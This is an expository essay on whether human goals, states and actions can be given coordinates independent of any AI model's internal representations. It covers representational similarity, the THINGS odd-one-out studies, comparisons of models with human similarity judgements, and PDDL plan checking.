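# Whether human meaning can be described in coordinates that do not depend on an AI model's own representations

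## The question and the terms it needs

A trained AI model keeps what it has learned about cups, kettles and tea in an internal state, usually a long list of numbers. A representation is the part of that state that stands for an input or a concept. Two models that learn separately end up with different numbers for the same thing, so a method for interpreting one model's numbers does not work on the other's. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of a fluffy Persian cat, which one image classifier represents with 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and another with 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23.

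The question is whether human goals, states and actions can be described in a way that belongs to no AI model but still applies to all models, including programs that store no lists of goals, states or actions. This would be an external description, meaning that people set its terms without using any model's internal states. The word "coordinates" is partly a metaphor here, so it helps to begin with what literal coordinates do.

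### What a coordinate system supplies

The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) maintains the system in which surveyors and satellites state positions on the Earth. As IERS's *Terrestrial reference systems and frames* (2019) defines it, the system has an origin (the Earth's centre of mass, oceans and atmosphere included), a unit (the metre) and axes (one towards the pole, one towards the prime meridian). It also has a rule for changing to another such system:

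X₂ = T + λRX₁

X₁ is a point's position in the old system and X₂ is its position in the new one. T moves the origin, λ changes the unit and R turns the axes. T takes three numbers, λ takes one and R takes three, and the same seven numbers convert every point.

Geodesists can locate the origin from the paths of satellites, which orbit the Earth's centre of mass. No technique can determine which way the axes ought to point, so geodesists settle that by convention. They also distinguish the system, which is a definition on paper, from a frame. Users only have access to a frame, which is a set of physical points with measured coordinates.

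For meaning, the axes would be ways in which things differ, such as size or whether one can drink from them. The origin would be an agreed reference case, and the unit would be an amount of difference that is the same everywhere. The rule of change would convert one model's numbers, or one person's similarity judgements, to the common system. Meaning may not have enough structure to need all four. Some proposals use a fixed vocabulary of kinds and relations instead of distances.

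### One request to three kinds of system

When someone says "bring me a cup of tea" to a household robot, what the robot does with the words depends on how its builders made it.

If it runs on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, the request becomes a set of vectors, lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows in a space of many dimensions. Each layer of the network adjusts each vector based on the others. A vector counts as the one for "cup" largely because of which other vectors lie near it, since none of its entries is labelled "cup". Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that in a language model, the vector for "dog" lies near those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and further from the one for "molasses".

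A symbolic planner, by contrast, holds statements and rules. One statement might be in(cup, cupboard), and the goal might be has(user, cup) and contains(cup, tea). A rule for pouring would list what must be true beforehand (the kettle holds hot water, the cup is within reach) and what becomes true afterwards. The symbols have no distances between them, so if the cupboard holds only mugs, the planner succeeds only if a programmer wrote down that a mug will do. Quigley and Maynard (2026) remark in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* that the hand-coded symbols of early AI "were meaningful mainly to programmers".

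A hybrid combines the two. A trained network converts camera images into symbols such as "cup", and a planner then works with those symbols. The hybrid's written goal can be identical to that of a planner alone, but what its symbols stand for depends on how the network learned to sort images.

The three robots may also differ in ontology, the set of kinds of things and relations that a person, program or model uses to describe the world. Researchers can read the planner's ontology in its code, but they have to infer the transformer's, if it has a definite one.

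### Three claims inside "model-independent"

People who call a description model-independent may be making any of three claims. The sentence "the user has a cup with hot tea in it" illustrates how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

A description of human meaning in coordinates is independent in statement if one can write it down without mentioning any model. Such a description plainly meets this test, but so does nearly any sentence about everyday things.

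It is independent in reference if something other than a model determines what its terms stand for. Suppose the sentence is the hybrid's goal, and the only definition of "cup" is "whatever the network labels as a cup". If engineers retrain the network and it stops labelling paper cups as cups, a different set of objects satisfies the goal, even though its wording has not changed. The goal is still independent in statement, but it is not independent in reference.

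It is independent in use if one can apply it to a new model without first learning a mapping from that model's internal states. Suppose an engineer wants to find out, from the inside, whether the transformer is pursuing this goal. The sentence gives no hint as to which of many thousands of numbers bear on tea. The engineer has to collect cases with tea and without, record the internal states, fit a mapping from those states to the terms of the sentence, and start again when the next model arrives. So independence in use fails too. (Checking whether the tea turned up is far easier, since one can look at the table. Use becomes demanding when the description has to cover what goes on inside the model.)

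Independence in statement is the easiest of the three kinds to achieve, and it establishes the least. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) is an attempt to formulate a transformer's semantic organisation without the particular mathematics and neural layout of the standard design, so that other kinds of system could share it. A general description of that organisation does not by itself settle what its terms are about, and the paper's conclusion says that the framework does not show formal interpretation to be sufficient for genuine content.

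Colour printing uses a description that is independent in statement and in reference but not in use. Every scanner, screen and printer has its own numbers for a given colour. The International Color Consortium, which sets the standard for passing colours between devices, uses a common space to convert between them. According to the consortium's *Making connections with iccMAX*, that space is based on experiments of the 1920s in which people matched colours by eye, and from which the international lighting commission (CIE) derived a "standard observer" in 1931. Two colours with the same coordinates look the same to that average observer under the same viewing conditions. The definition does not refer to any printer, but a printer cannot use the common space until someone has measured a set of its colours and built a profile, the file that converts between its numbers and the common ones.

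Two further details of the colour system bear on meaning. First, equal distances in the original coordinates did not match equal differences to the eye, so in 1976 the CIE adopted a second set that matched them more closely. The original system recorded which colours look the same, but it was not a good measure of how different two colours look. Second, most devices cannot produce every colour in the common space, so the standard offers four ways of handling the missing ones, each a compromise. A model might likewise lack an internal distinction that the external description makes, and a better mapping would not create it.

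Defining what words refer to independently of a robot's representations does not make the robot itself understand anything. Linking a symbol to a particular thing in the world is called grounding, and Quigley and Maynard require that the link run through mechanisms inside the agent. On their stricter standard, the agent must also have acquired those mechanisms by learning or evolution. An outside analyst can test the robot in its kitchen against a list of intended meanings, but on their account the list does not by itself give the robot meaning. The external description could therefore specify what "cup" refers to while the robot's own "cup" is linked to the wrong objects.

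### Cup, mug and kettle

Independence in use is hard to get even if two models have learned much the same things. A toy example shows most of the difficulty. Model A represents three items as points in a plane, with cup at (0,0), mug at (1,0) and kettle at (0,2). The cup is 1 from the mug and 2 from the kettle, and the mug and kettle are about 2.24 apart.

Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves the mug to (0,1) and the kettle to (−2,0) but leaves every distance unchanged. If model B stores the rotated version, only its coordinates differ from model A's. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe the information in a vector of such coordinates as "relational, not absolute", so a vector on its own carries no information.

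Stretching the first axis of the original plane threefold moves the mug to (3,0) and leaves the kettle at (0,2), so the kettle is now the cup's nearest neighbour. No information is lost, since dividing the first coordinate by three restores the original, but anyone who judges similarity of meaning by distance will conclude that this model treats a cup as more like a kettle than like a mug.

Two representations are "the same up to a transformation" when they differ only by a change of some stated kind, and the phrase means little unless the kind is named. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. Each representation is a table with one row per item and one column per neuron. Two such tables, R and R′, are equivalent with respect to a group of transformations if some φ in the group gives φ(R) = R′. The paper lists six groups in common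 use, and the three items can illustrate each.

| Change | Effect on the example | Distances | Angles seen from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the axes | mug (0,1), kettle (2,0) | kept | kept |
| Rotate or reflect | turned 90°: mug (0,1), kettle (−2,0) | kept | kept |
| Scale everything equally | doubled: mug (2,0), kettle (0,4) | all multiplied by one factor | kept |
| Shift everything | by (1,1): cup (1,1), mug (2,1), kettle (1,3) | kept | mug–kettle angle falls from 90° to 45° |
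| Any invertible linear map | first axis tripled: mug (3,0), kettle (0,2) | not kept in general | not kept in general, though this stretch happens to keep the right angle |
| Any affine map (linear map plus shift) | tripled, then shifted by (1,1): cup (1,1), mug (4,1), kettle (1,3) | not kept in general | not kept in general |

A representation's metric geometry consists of the numerical distances, angles and similarities between its items. Its relational structure is coarser and records only which items are neighbours or linked, regardless of distance. A stretch by a factor of 1.5 puts the mug at 1.5 from the cup, which changes the metric geometry but not any item's nearest neighbour. A stretch by more than a factor of two also changes the relational structure. Two models could therefore have the same neighbours for every item but differ in every distance, so a claim that models "share a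 geometry" might refer to their metric geometry or only to their relational structure.

Researchers disagree about which group of transformations to treat as harmless when comparing neural networks. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument for including all invertible linear maps, based on the fact that the next layer of the network could undo any of them without changing the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for the narrower group of rotations and reflections, which preserve distances. The wider groups can make models match too easily. An affine map can carry any triangle in a plane exactly onto any other, so with three items model A will match every rival perfectly, even one that swaps the cup and the kettle. The comparison can fail only with a fourth item. Real networks often have more neurons than a study has test items, and linear maps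 then cause the same problem on a larger scale.

Klabunde and colleagues note that even rotation can do harm when the axes already have meanings, as when one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Coordinates built from human terms would presumably have such axes, and rotating them would destroy the meanings people had given them.

Five training runs that Maiorca describes seem close to the harmless case. Each run trained the same kind of network on images of handwritten digits. A standard method of flattening many dimensions into a picture gave five nearly identical pictures when fitted to each run separately, but badly misaligned ones when fitted to one run and applied to the other four. This is roughly what one would expect from the turned plane, though it is an easy case because the runs shared both their data and their design.

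To translate between the representations of two runs, a researcher needs anchors, which are items known to mean the same in both. Suppose B keeps all of A's distances, and the researcher knows where B puts the cup and the mug. The kettle could still be in either of two places, one on each side of the line through the cup and the mug, and the researcher needs a third anchor to tell which. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can need many more anchors, though Maiorca cites measurements in which representations fill far fewer dimensions than the network provides. Anchors play the same role as the printer's measured colours, and the need for them makes independence in use much harder to reach than independence in statement.

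### Three views and five disputes

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal states represent, would like findings about one model to apply to others. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, need to say when a goal in a person's terms is the same as a goal in a machine's terms. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *what is the alignment problem* said the biggest piece it left out was what "aligned" means between goals in different ontologies.

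One view is that people can build the common system from human judgements and facts about the world, much as the colour standard came from people matching lights. Another is that researchers can recover it from what models share. The boldest version of this second view is the hypothesis that capable models are converging on one representation. Others reject both views and hold that no such system is possible without an interpreter, because structure alone does not determine what it is about, however widely models share it. Ramidi and Scharp fit no single camp, since they accept the evidence for shared structure but suspect that this structure may reflect the algorithms, human brains or conditions on Earth rather than anything universal.

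Five disputes divide these views, and each arises most sharply once one grants something on the one before:

1. What do different models in fact share? Recovery needs substantial overlap, and it matters whether the overlap is in metric geometry or only in relational structure.
2. Does training force that overlap? This is the problem of identifiability: how far the data and the training objective determine a representation, and up to which transformation. Without an answer, agreement among today's models is no guarantee about tomorrow's.
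3. Do human terms match what a model computes? A model's structure could be perfectly stable and still have no part that corresponds to "cup".
4. Do people share one space of meanings? Colour has a usable average observer. For "a proper cup of tea" the average of a thousand drinkers might describe nobody's.
5. Do goals and actions survive a change of world model? "Bring me the cup" presupposes an object that stays the same cup from the cupboard to the table, and a system might predict the kitchen very well without representing any such object.

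## Coordinates measured from human judgements

Psychologists were measuring meaning in people decades before anyone compared two neural networks. They usually give many people a simple task, such as rating words or picking the odd one out of three pictures, and then look for a small number of dimensions that account for the answers. Deriving the dimensions from the answers is the hard part, but if this works, the dimensions can be defined without examining a neural network, just as the standard observer for colour was defined without reference to a printer.

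### Ratings between opposed adjectives

The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A participant sees a word, say "kettle", above a list of seven-step scales. Each scale runs between two opposite adjectives, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow, and the participant marks where the kettle belongs on each scale.

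Osgood then worked out which scales go together. People tend to rate the same words as good, pleasant and clean, so those scales carry much the same information. Factor analysis replaces such a group of scales with one underlying variable, called a factor. In an early study with 50 scales, three factors accounted for most of the shared variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (fast or slow). Evaluation accounted for about a third of all the variation in the ratings, and potency and activity for less than a tenth each. A word's scores on the three factors are its coordinates in a three-dimensional space, and the straight-line distance between two points measures how much the words differ.

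Osgood's three axes do not depend on any AI model, but they capture the feeling a word carries much better than the thing it refers to. "Tea" and "armchair" might both be rated good, weak and slow, so three coordinates would not be enough to tell them apart. The results also depend on which scales the researcher includes, because a factor can appear only if some of the scales relate to it. Factor analysis finds the three-dimensional space that fits the ratings but does not fix the directions of the axes within it, so the analyst has to choose directions that are easy to interpret.

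### Regions and patterns of force

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors builds meanings out of quality dimensions, which are ways in which things can differ, such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue. Dimensions that always come together form a domain. For example, a patch with a hue also has a brightness and a saturation, so these three make up the colour domain. A property such as "red" is a region in one domain. A concept such as "cup" combines regions from several domains (shape, size, material, what people do with it) and includes how much each domain matters.

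His central claim is that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that if two points lie in the region, so does everything between them. If two shades are both red, any shade between them is red as well. Prototypes offer one explanation. Suppose people remember a typical example of each category and put a new item with the nearest one. An item x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when

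|x − p|² < |x − q|², which simplifies to 2(q − p)·x < |q|² − |p|²

The squared term in x cancels, so the boundary between two categories is flat, and a region enclosed only by such boundaries is convex. A handful of prototypes is enough for a learner to divide the whole space into categories.

Convexity also survives a great deal. Even an affine map takes straight lines to straight lines, so a convex region stays convex under changes that ruin every distance. Two systems could disagree about how far a cup is from a kettle and still agree that cups form a convex region. (They might not agree on which things are cups, since stretching the space can change which prototype is nearest.)

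In *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014), Gärdenfors extends the scheme to actions, which he treats as patterns of force. Walking and running are different patterns, while a nudge and a shove differ mainly in strength. An event combines a force vector for what the agent does with a result vector for what changes in the thing acted on. Pouring tea would combine an arm movement with a change in the tea's location.

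A description in a conceptual space can be stated without mentioning a model's representations. Where people can measure its dimensions, as with weight or hue, what it refers to does not depend on the model either. But the theory of conceptual spaces specifies only the format of meanings, so somebody still has to find the dimensions that distinguish cups from everything else in a kitchen.

### The odd one out of three

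The THINGS project, led by the cognitive neuroscientist Martin Hebart, tries to find coordinates for meaning in human judgements without choosing them in advance. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Earlier researchers had asked people to list the properties of objects or to rate objects on dimensions chosen by experts. Zheng and colleagues point out that people listing properties leave out those the situation does not bring to mind (few would mention that a tomato can be thrown), and that experts have to specify their dimensions beforehand.

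Online workers saw uncaptioned photographs of three objects and picked the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing any pair. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but might not if it is wine. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

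The method gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity S of two objects is their dot product: multiply their values on each dimension and add up the results. For objects i, j and k, the probability that people pair i with j and reject k is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "for drinking" and "metallic", with the cup at (2, 0), the mug at (1, 0) and the kettle at (0.5, 2). The similarities are 2 for cup and mug, 1 for cup and kettle, and 0.5 for mug and kettle. The formula predicts that about 63 per cent of people will reject the kettle, 23 per cent the mug and 14 per cent the cup.

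A program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to maximise the predicted probability of the choices people made, minus a penalty that grows with the sum of the numbers. The penalty pushes each number towards zero unless it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Zheng and colleagues used 1,450,119 human choices about triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, a little over a thousandth of the possible triplets. They started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49, and a typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. The coordinates predicted 63.7 per cent of choices on new triplets. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and the best possible score was about 67.3 per cent, because people disagree and a model can do no better than always predict the most common choice. In a harder test, the researchers removed every triplet containing any two of 48 chosen objects from the training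 data. The predicted similarities among those objects still correlated with the measured ones at 0.90, compared with at most 0.39 for vectors computed from the use of words in text.

*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presented the result as a set of "core dimensions" for making sense of objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the data to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. The forecast from smaller samples was about 66.5 dimensions at this size, and the larger dataset produced 66. Overall prediction did not improve (64.1 per cent, against a ceiling near 68), but the new dimensions made finer distinctions, separating dessert from food and green from plants.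 Predictions of similarity within a category, such as among animals, improved on seven of eight outside datasets. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which is about aligning multimodal language models with these dimensions, uses labels such as "metallic or artificial", "fluid-related or drink-related" and "tubular".

### Why the axes do not simply rotate

The axes in Osgood's factor analysis could rotate freely, and at first sight the same is true here. Let X be the table of coordinates, with one row per object. The predictions depend on X only through the table of dot products, XXᵀ. For any rotation or reflection Q,

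(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because QQᵀ is the identity. Infinitely many sets of axes therefore predict every choice equally well, and on most of them a high score would mean nothing one could name. Similarity scores alone cannot single out "metallic".

The two constraints do that, as the three kitchen objects show. Rotating the points clockwise by any amount makes the cup's second number negative, which the constraint on signs rules out. The points can turn anticlockwise by about 14 degrees before the kettle's first number falls below zero. Within that range, the penalty favours the original position, where the six numbers add up to 5.5, the lowest total the constraints allow. After a turn of 10 degrees they add up to about 5.68, because the cup and mug have gained small amounts of "metallic".

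More generally, if every axis has at least one object that scores on that axis and no other, the only rotations or reflections that keep all the coordinates non-negative are those that reorder the axes. Real objects meet this condition only roughly, so the axes are mostly, but not perfectly, reproducible. When Zheng and colleagues ran the program 11 more times from different random starting points, each run produced between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which about 39 on average had a close match in any other run.

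The method also supplies an origin and a unit. Zero on an axis means that the property plays no part in the object's similarities. The unit is set by how lopsided people's choices are, because doubling every coordinate would quadruple the dot products and predict far more lopsided choices than people make. THINGS therefore has most of what a coordinate system needs. But the researchers chose to favour sparse, non-negative numbers, on the grounds that any one object has only a few of all possible properties. That choice settles the direction of the axes, which geodesists also have to set by convention, though the convention here has some basis in psychology.

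### Actions, mental states and goals

*How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) notes that the original study covered only concrete concepts. The nearest equivalent for actions is *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau, 2025). In that study, 6,036 people watched silent one-second videos, drawn from a set with three videos for each of 256 kinds of action, and picked the odd one out. After careless responses were discarded, the same method applied to the remaining 779,467 choices gave 28 dimensions, including craft, sport, food, mouth and interaction. Eating scores on mouth and food, and kissing on mouth and interaction.

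People agreed with one another less about the videos (57 per cent consistency) than about the object pictures. Bockes and colleagues also had 21 new participants place 20 of the videos directly on each dimension. The similarities implied by these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the fitted coordinates, so people who had never seen the model could use its axes. A neural network helped to select the clips and balance the categories, and ChatGPT-4 condensed the participants' labels into short names. Neither determined which videos people found alike, so the axes are independent in reference.

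Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir had earlier proposed six dimensions for actions: abstraction, creation, tradition, food, animacy and spiritualism. In *Perceiving actions before they happen* they give the example of designing a wedding cake, which is high on all six. For *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, the researchers had separate groups of people rate verbs on these dimensions to test whether this kind of knowledge explains why people are good at judging which action follows which. This is a more practical test than predicting similarity. But the definitions given to raters partly describe how a verb is used in language rather than what the person is doing. For instance, actions at the "worship" end "tend to be used in the context of religion, poetry or metaphor".

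For mental states, Tamir and colleagues (2016) had people rate states on dimensions that psychologists had already proposed, reduced the ratings to a few components, and tested these against brain activity. According to *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, participants in a scanner thought about up to 60 states, such as drunkenness or satisfaction. Rationality, social impact and valence (how pleasant the state is) explained a significant part of the differences between the brain responses. That part may still be small, and the result doesn't show that the dimensions predict what someone will say or do. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* suggests that states might not need axes of their own, since the brain seems to represent a state partly as a sum of the actions it makes likely. The evidence for this is mixed, because across all the brain areas involved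 in each domain, similar actions predicted similar responses to situations but not to mental states.

Goals have the weakest coordinates. Chulef, Read and Walsh (2001) asked people of different ages to sort 135 goals into groups by similarity. They then used cluster analysis, which joins the most similar items first and then joins the groups, to arrange the goals into a tree of 30 clusters, which has no axes. Wilkowski and colleagues (2020) narrowed a list of more than 140,000 English nouns to about a thousand that name goals, and asked people how committed they were to each. Factor analysis gave four dimensions: prominence (power, money, glory), inclusiveness (accepting people of all kinds), negativity prevention (avoiding unpleasantness) and tradition.

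Unlike the THINGS axes, these four factors place two goals close together when the same people want both, whether or not the goals resemble each other. Religion and family can share a factor because people who care about one tend to care about the other. A goal's position therefore gives some idea of who is likely to have it, but not of what would count as achieving it. Both teams found agreement between groups of people, which is a weaker test than predicting new choices. "Bring me a cup of tea" is too specific to have its own place in either scheme.

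### Putting models into human coordinates

Researchers can compare a model with these coordinates by asking it for judgements or by computing with its internal states. Du and colleagues (2025) asked for judgements. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Du's team gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, and analysed 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects. They fitted separate 66-dimensional coordinates to the choices of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The models' coordinates aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces or places.

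The agreement in content is stronger evidence than the matching number of axes, which is affected by the settings of the fitting program. Because the human axes came from human choices, the study shows independence in statement and in reference. It also shows a limited kind of independence in use, because the researchers needed only the models' answers, not their internal states. They could put the same questions to a symbolic planner if a programmer gave it a way to compare objects. But coordinates obtained this way describe a system's answers about similarity, and do not show what the system uses when it plans how to make tea.

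*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) used a method closer to Osgood's, comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human data on 4,442 words along dimensions that researchers had chosen beforehand. Both models aligned strongly with people on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, such as emotion, and less well on sensory and motor dimensions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the latter, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. This is independence in use in the same limited sense, and it shows that the fit can be good on some axes of a system and poor on others. Both studies used models that their makers have long since replaced, so the size of the gaps is probably out of date.

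Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated odd-one-out choices from the internal states of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They gave it 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they computed the dot products between the network's internal vectors and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They then fitted coordinates separately to these simulated choices and to the 4.7 million human ones, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

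The human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55. Individual axes correlated at up to 0.80, but the correlations were weaker further down the list. Raters who did not know which axes came from people judged most of the human axes to be about meaning, and many more of the network's to be visual or mixed. Axes that seemed to match could also differ on particular pictures. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" axis, while cages and mesh, which presumably often appear in photographs of animals, scored high. In many triplets, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons.

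The single figure of 0.55 would have hidden much of this, but the human axes made it visible. The axes are still independent of the model in statement and reference, but the comparison was not independent in use, because Mahner and colleagues had to record VGG-16's internal states and fit new dimensions to them. They found less visual bias in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already found that networks trained on images and text did best on almost every human dimension, while networks trained on the standard ImageNet pictures did worst on an animal-related one.

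One can also train a network to fit. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, learned an affine map, x′ = Wx + b, that changes a network's vector x so that its dot products reproduce human choices in THINGS. They used the adjusted network as a teacher, whose similarity judgements on further images served to train other networks. They then tested the results on new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. The 2024 preprint of the paper reports gains for fine distinctions too, although the THINGS choices the teacher learned from are mostly about coarse ones. In one of the three settings, the trained networks matched the majority's choice more often than the 89.21 per cent at which people agreed among themselves. (That does not make them more human than humans. A network that always sides with the majority will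 beat the average person on this measure.)

The target was again independent in statement and reference, but not in use, because W and b map from the model's internal states. Training can build the human similarities into a network so that its own dot products give them without W and b. But dot products do not change under rotation, so even a network that reproduces every human similarity need not have a "metallic" axis.

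Researchers also depend partly on neural networks when they place something new in the human space. Human choices give coordinates for one photograph of each object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used CLIP to predict coordinates for other pictures, such as a green apple where the original was red. CLIP is a convenience here, since its predictions are calibrated to human judgements. If the prediction for the green apple looks wrong, researchers can check it by asking people.

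### How far the axes depend on the experiment

The main objection is that the axes may reflect the experiment more than the human mind. Different stimuli, tasks or fitting programs might produce different axes, in which case the human coordinates would be one arbitrary set among many.

There is plenty of evidence for each part of the objection. On stimuli, *Core dimensions of human material perception* used a similar method on 600 pictures of materials and found 36 dimensions. One of the THINGS axes is labelled "wood-related or brown", probably because most wooden things in the pictures are brown. On tasks, studies of actions have found three, four, six or 28 dimensions. Vinton and colleagues, who found four in *Four fundamental dimensions underlie the perception of human actions*, attribute the differences to method. Their participants rated moving actions on 23 characteristics. In the study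 that found three dimensions, participants arranged still images by meaning, and Thornton and Tamir's participants judged verbs, many of which name things that no human body can do.

The clearest evidence on fitting comes from *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022). They replaced Zheng's penalty with a different assumption about which values are likely (most are close to zero and the rest are spread widely) and a statistical rule for dropping dimensions. They then ran both methods on the same choices.

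| Items compared | Zheng's method | VICE | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 52 dimensions, 63.7% | 44 dimensions, 63.8% | 67.3% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 22 dimensions, 56.2% | 21 dimensions, 55.9% | 60.7% |
| 36 foods | 16 dimensions, 69.8% | 5 dimensions, 69.3% | – |

The dimension counts are averages over 20 runs. For foods, one method finds three times as many dimensions as the other but predicts no better. In *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) show that the 66 THINGS axes correlate with one another and that the variation along successive independent directions declines gradually, without a cutoff. They expect that relaxing the constraints would reveal well over 66 dimensions.

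However, the same table shows that accuracy hardly changes when the number of dimensions does. The choice of method mostly affects how finely the similarities are divided, while the similarities themselves are much steadier. The growth from 49 to 66 dimensions fits this, since many of the old axes reappeared nearly unchanged and some of the new ones were parts of old ones. The ratings that 21 people gave Bockes's videos also showed that the axes are not arbitrary labels.

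Coordinates can depend on the conditions under which they were measured without being arbitrary. The standard observer for colour assumes a small patch in the centre of the eye's view, and in 1964 the CIE added a second observer for larger patches, so users of colour coordinates state which observer they mean. Users of THINGS could likewise state its pictures, task, sparsity setting and participants, who were online workers and might sort foods differently from chefs. Coordinates can depend on such choices by researchers and still be independent of AI models.

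This seems a fair answer about the fitting method but only a partial one about the task. It means giving up a uniquely correct list of axes, and it leaves separate systems for objects, materials, actions and states, with no agreed rule for converting between them. The dependence on stimuli is harder to answer, because no method can find a dimension along which the items do not visibly differ. For example, a silent one-second video of a person carrying a cup of tea looks the same whether they are about to serve it to a guest or pour it down the sink.

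## States, actions and goals written in symbols

A formal language can easily express the difference between serving the tea and pouring it away, because it lets people write down which facts should be true at the end. Using such a language is the other way to build a description from people and the world. People agree on a vocabulary, state the goal in it, and check any system's behaviour against that statement.

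### A cup of tea in planning notation

The usual notation goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver built at the Stanford Research Institute. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971) explain in *STRIPS*, the program represents the world as a collection of logical formulas and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a collection from which it can prove the goal. Later planners mostly use a simpler version, in which a state is a list of facts and anything not on the list is false. The household robot's kitchen might start with three facts:

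in(cup, cupboard), empty(cup), contains(pot, tea)

In a planner's rule for an action, the facts required beforehand are called preconditions and the changes are called effects. Here is "fill cup" in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the successor to the STRIPS notation, with ?c standing for a cup and ?p for a pot:

```
(:action fill
  :parameters (?c ?p)
  :precondition (and (on ?c table) (empty ?c) (contains ?p tea))
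  :effect (and (contains ?c tea) (not (empty ?c))))
```

If s is the current state, an action with preconditions P is possible when P ⊆ s, meaning that every precondition is on the list. The action then removes some facts D, adds others A, and gives the new state

s′ = (s − D) ∪ A

For "fill cup", D is empty(cup) and A is contains(cup, tea). The goal, has(user, cup) and contains(cup, tea), is a condition on states, so it covers every state that includes these two facts, whatever else is true in the kitchen. With two more actions, one for taking the cup out and one for serving it, the robot has a plan:

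| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | in(cup, cupboard), empty(cup), contains(pot, tea) |
| Take out cup | on(cup, table), empty(cup), contains(pot, tea) |
| Fill cup | on(cup, table), contains(cup, tea), contains(pot, tea) |
| Serve cup | has(user, cup), contains(cup, tea), contains(pot, tea) |

A simple program can check such a plan. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads the list of actions, tests whether each action's preconditions hold in the current state, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. If the robot's plan served the cup before filling it, the check would fail at "fill cup", because the cup would no longer be on the table. VAL, a widely used program, does the same for PDDL plans in general.

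PDDL was meant to be neutral between planners. Drew McDermott and colleagues designed it for a planning competition in 1998, and *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* says the aim was to let all the competing planners use the same input. The original manual, *PDDL*, says the language should express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true and what actions do, as distinct from the "advice" that most planners also need.

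Whether a plan is valid depends only on the description and the list of actions. The same list gets the same result whether a transformer, a search program or a child produced it, and checking it doesn't require recording the producer's internal state. So the description can be stated, and plans can be checked against it, without using a model's own representations.

Independence in reference takes more work. A robot that moves its arm doesn't produce a list of actions, so someone or something has to convert what happened in the kitchen into facts such as contains(cup, tea). If a person does this by looking into the cup, the fact's meaning doesn't depend on any model. Independence in reference is lost when the robot's own network supplies the fact, as it was for the hybrid robot's "cup". Even a perfect check covers only what the system did or proposed to do, not what goes on inside it or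 what it would do next.

### Goals that cover more than the last moment

A condition on the final state leaves out much of what people want. The plan above would still meet the condition if the robot carried the cup around the garden first. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a goal as a program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score.

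Researchers put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent single-player games with scoring rules. They then translated 98 of the games by hand into a language derived from PDDL, adding new elements for rules that PDDL could not express. The language can express order in time, as in a game where the player throws a ball from the rug and the ball must then land in the bin. An interpreter steps through a recording of the room and the player's actions, tracks which conditions the player has met, and awards the points. The recordings came from people, but the interpreter uses only the player's actions and their results, so it could in principle score a machine in the same way.

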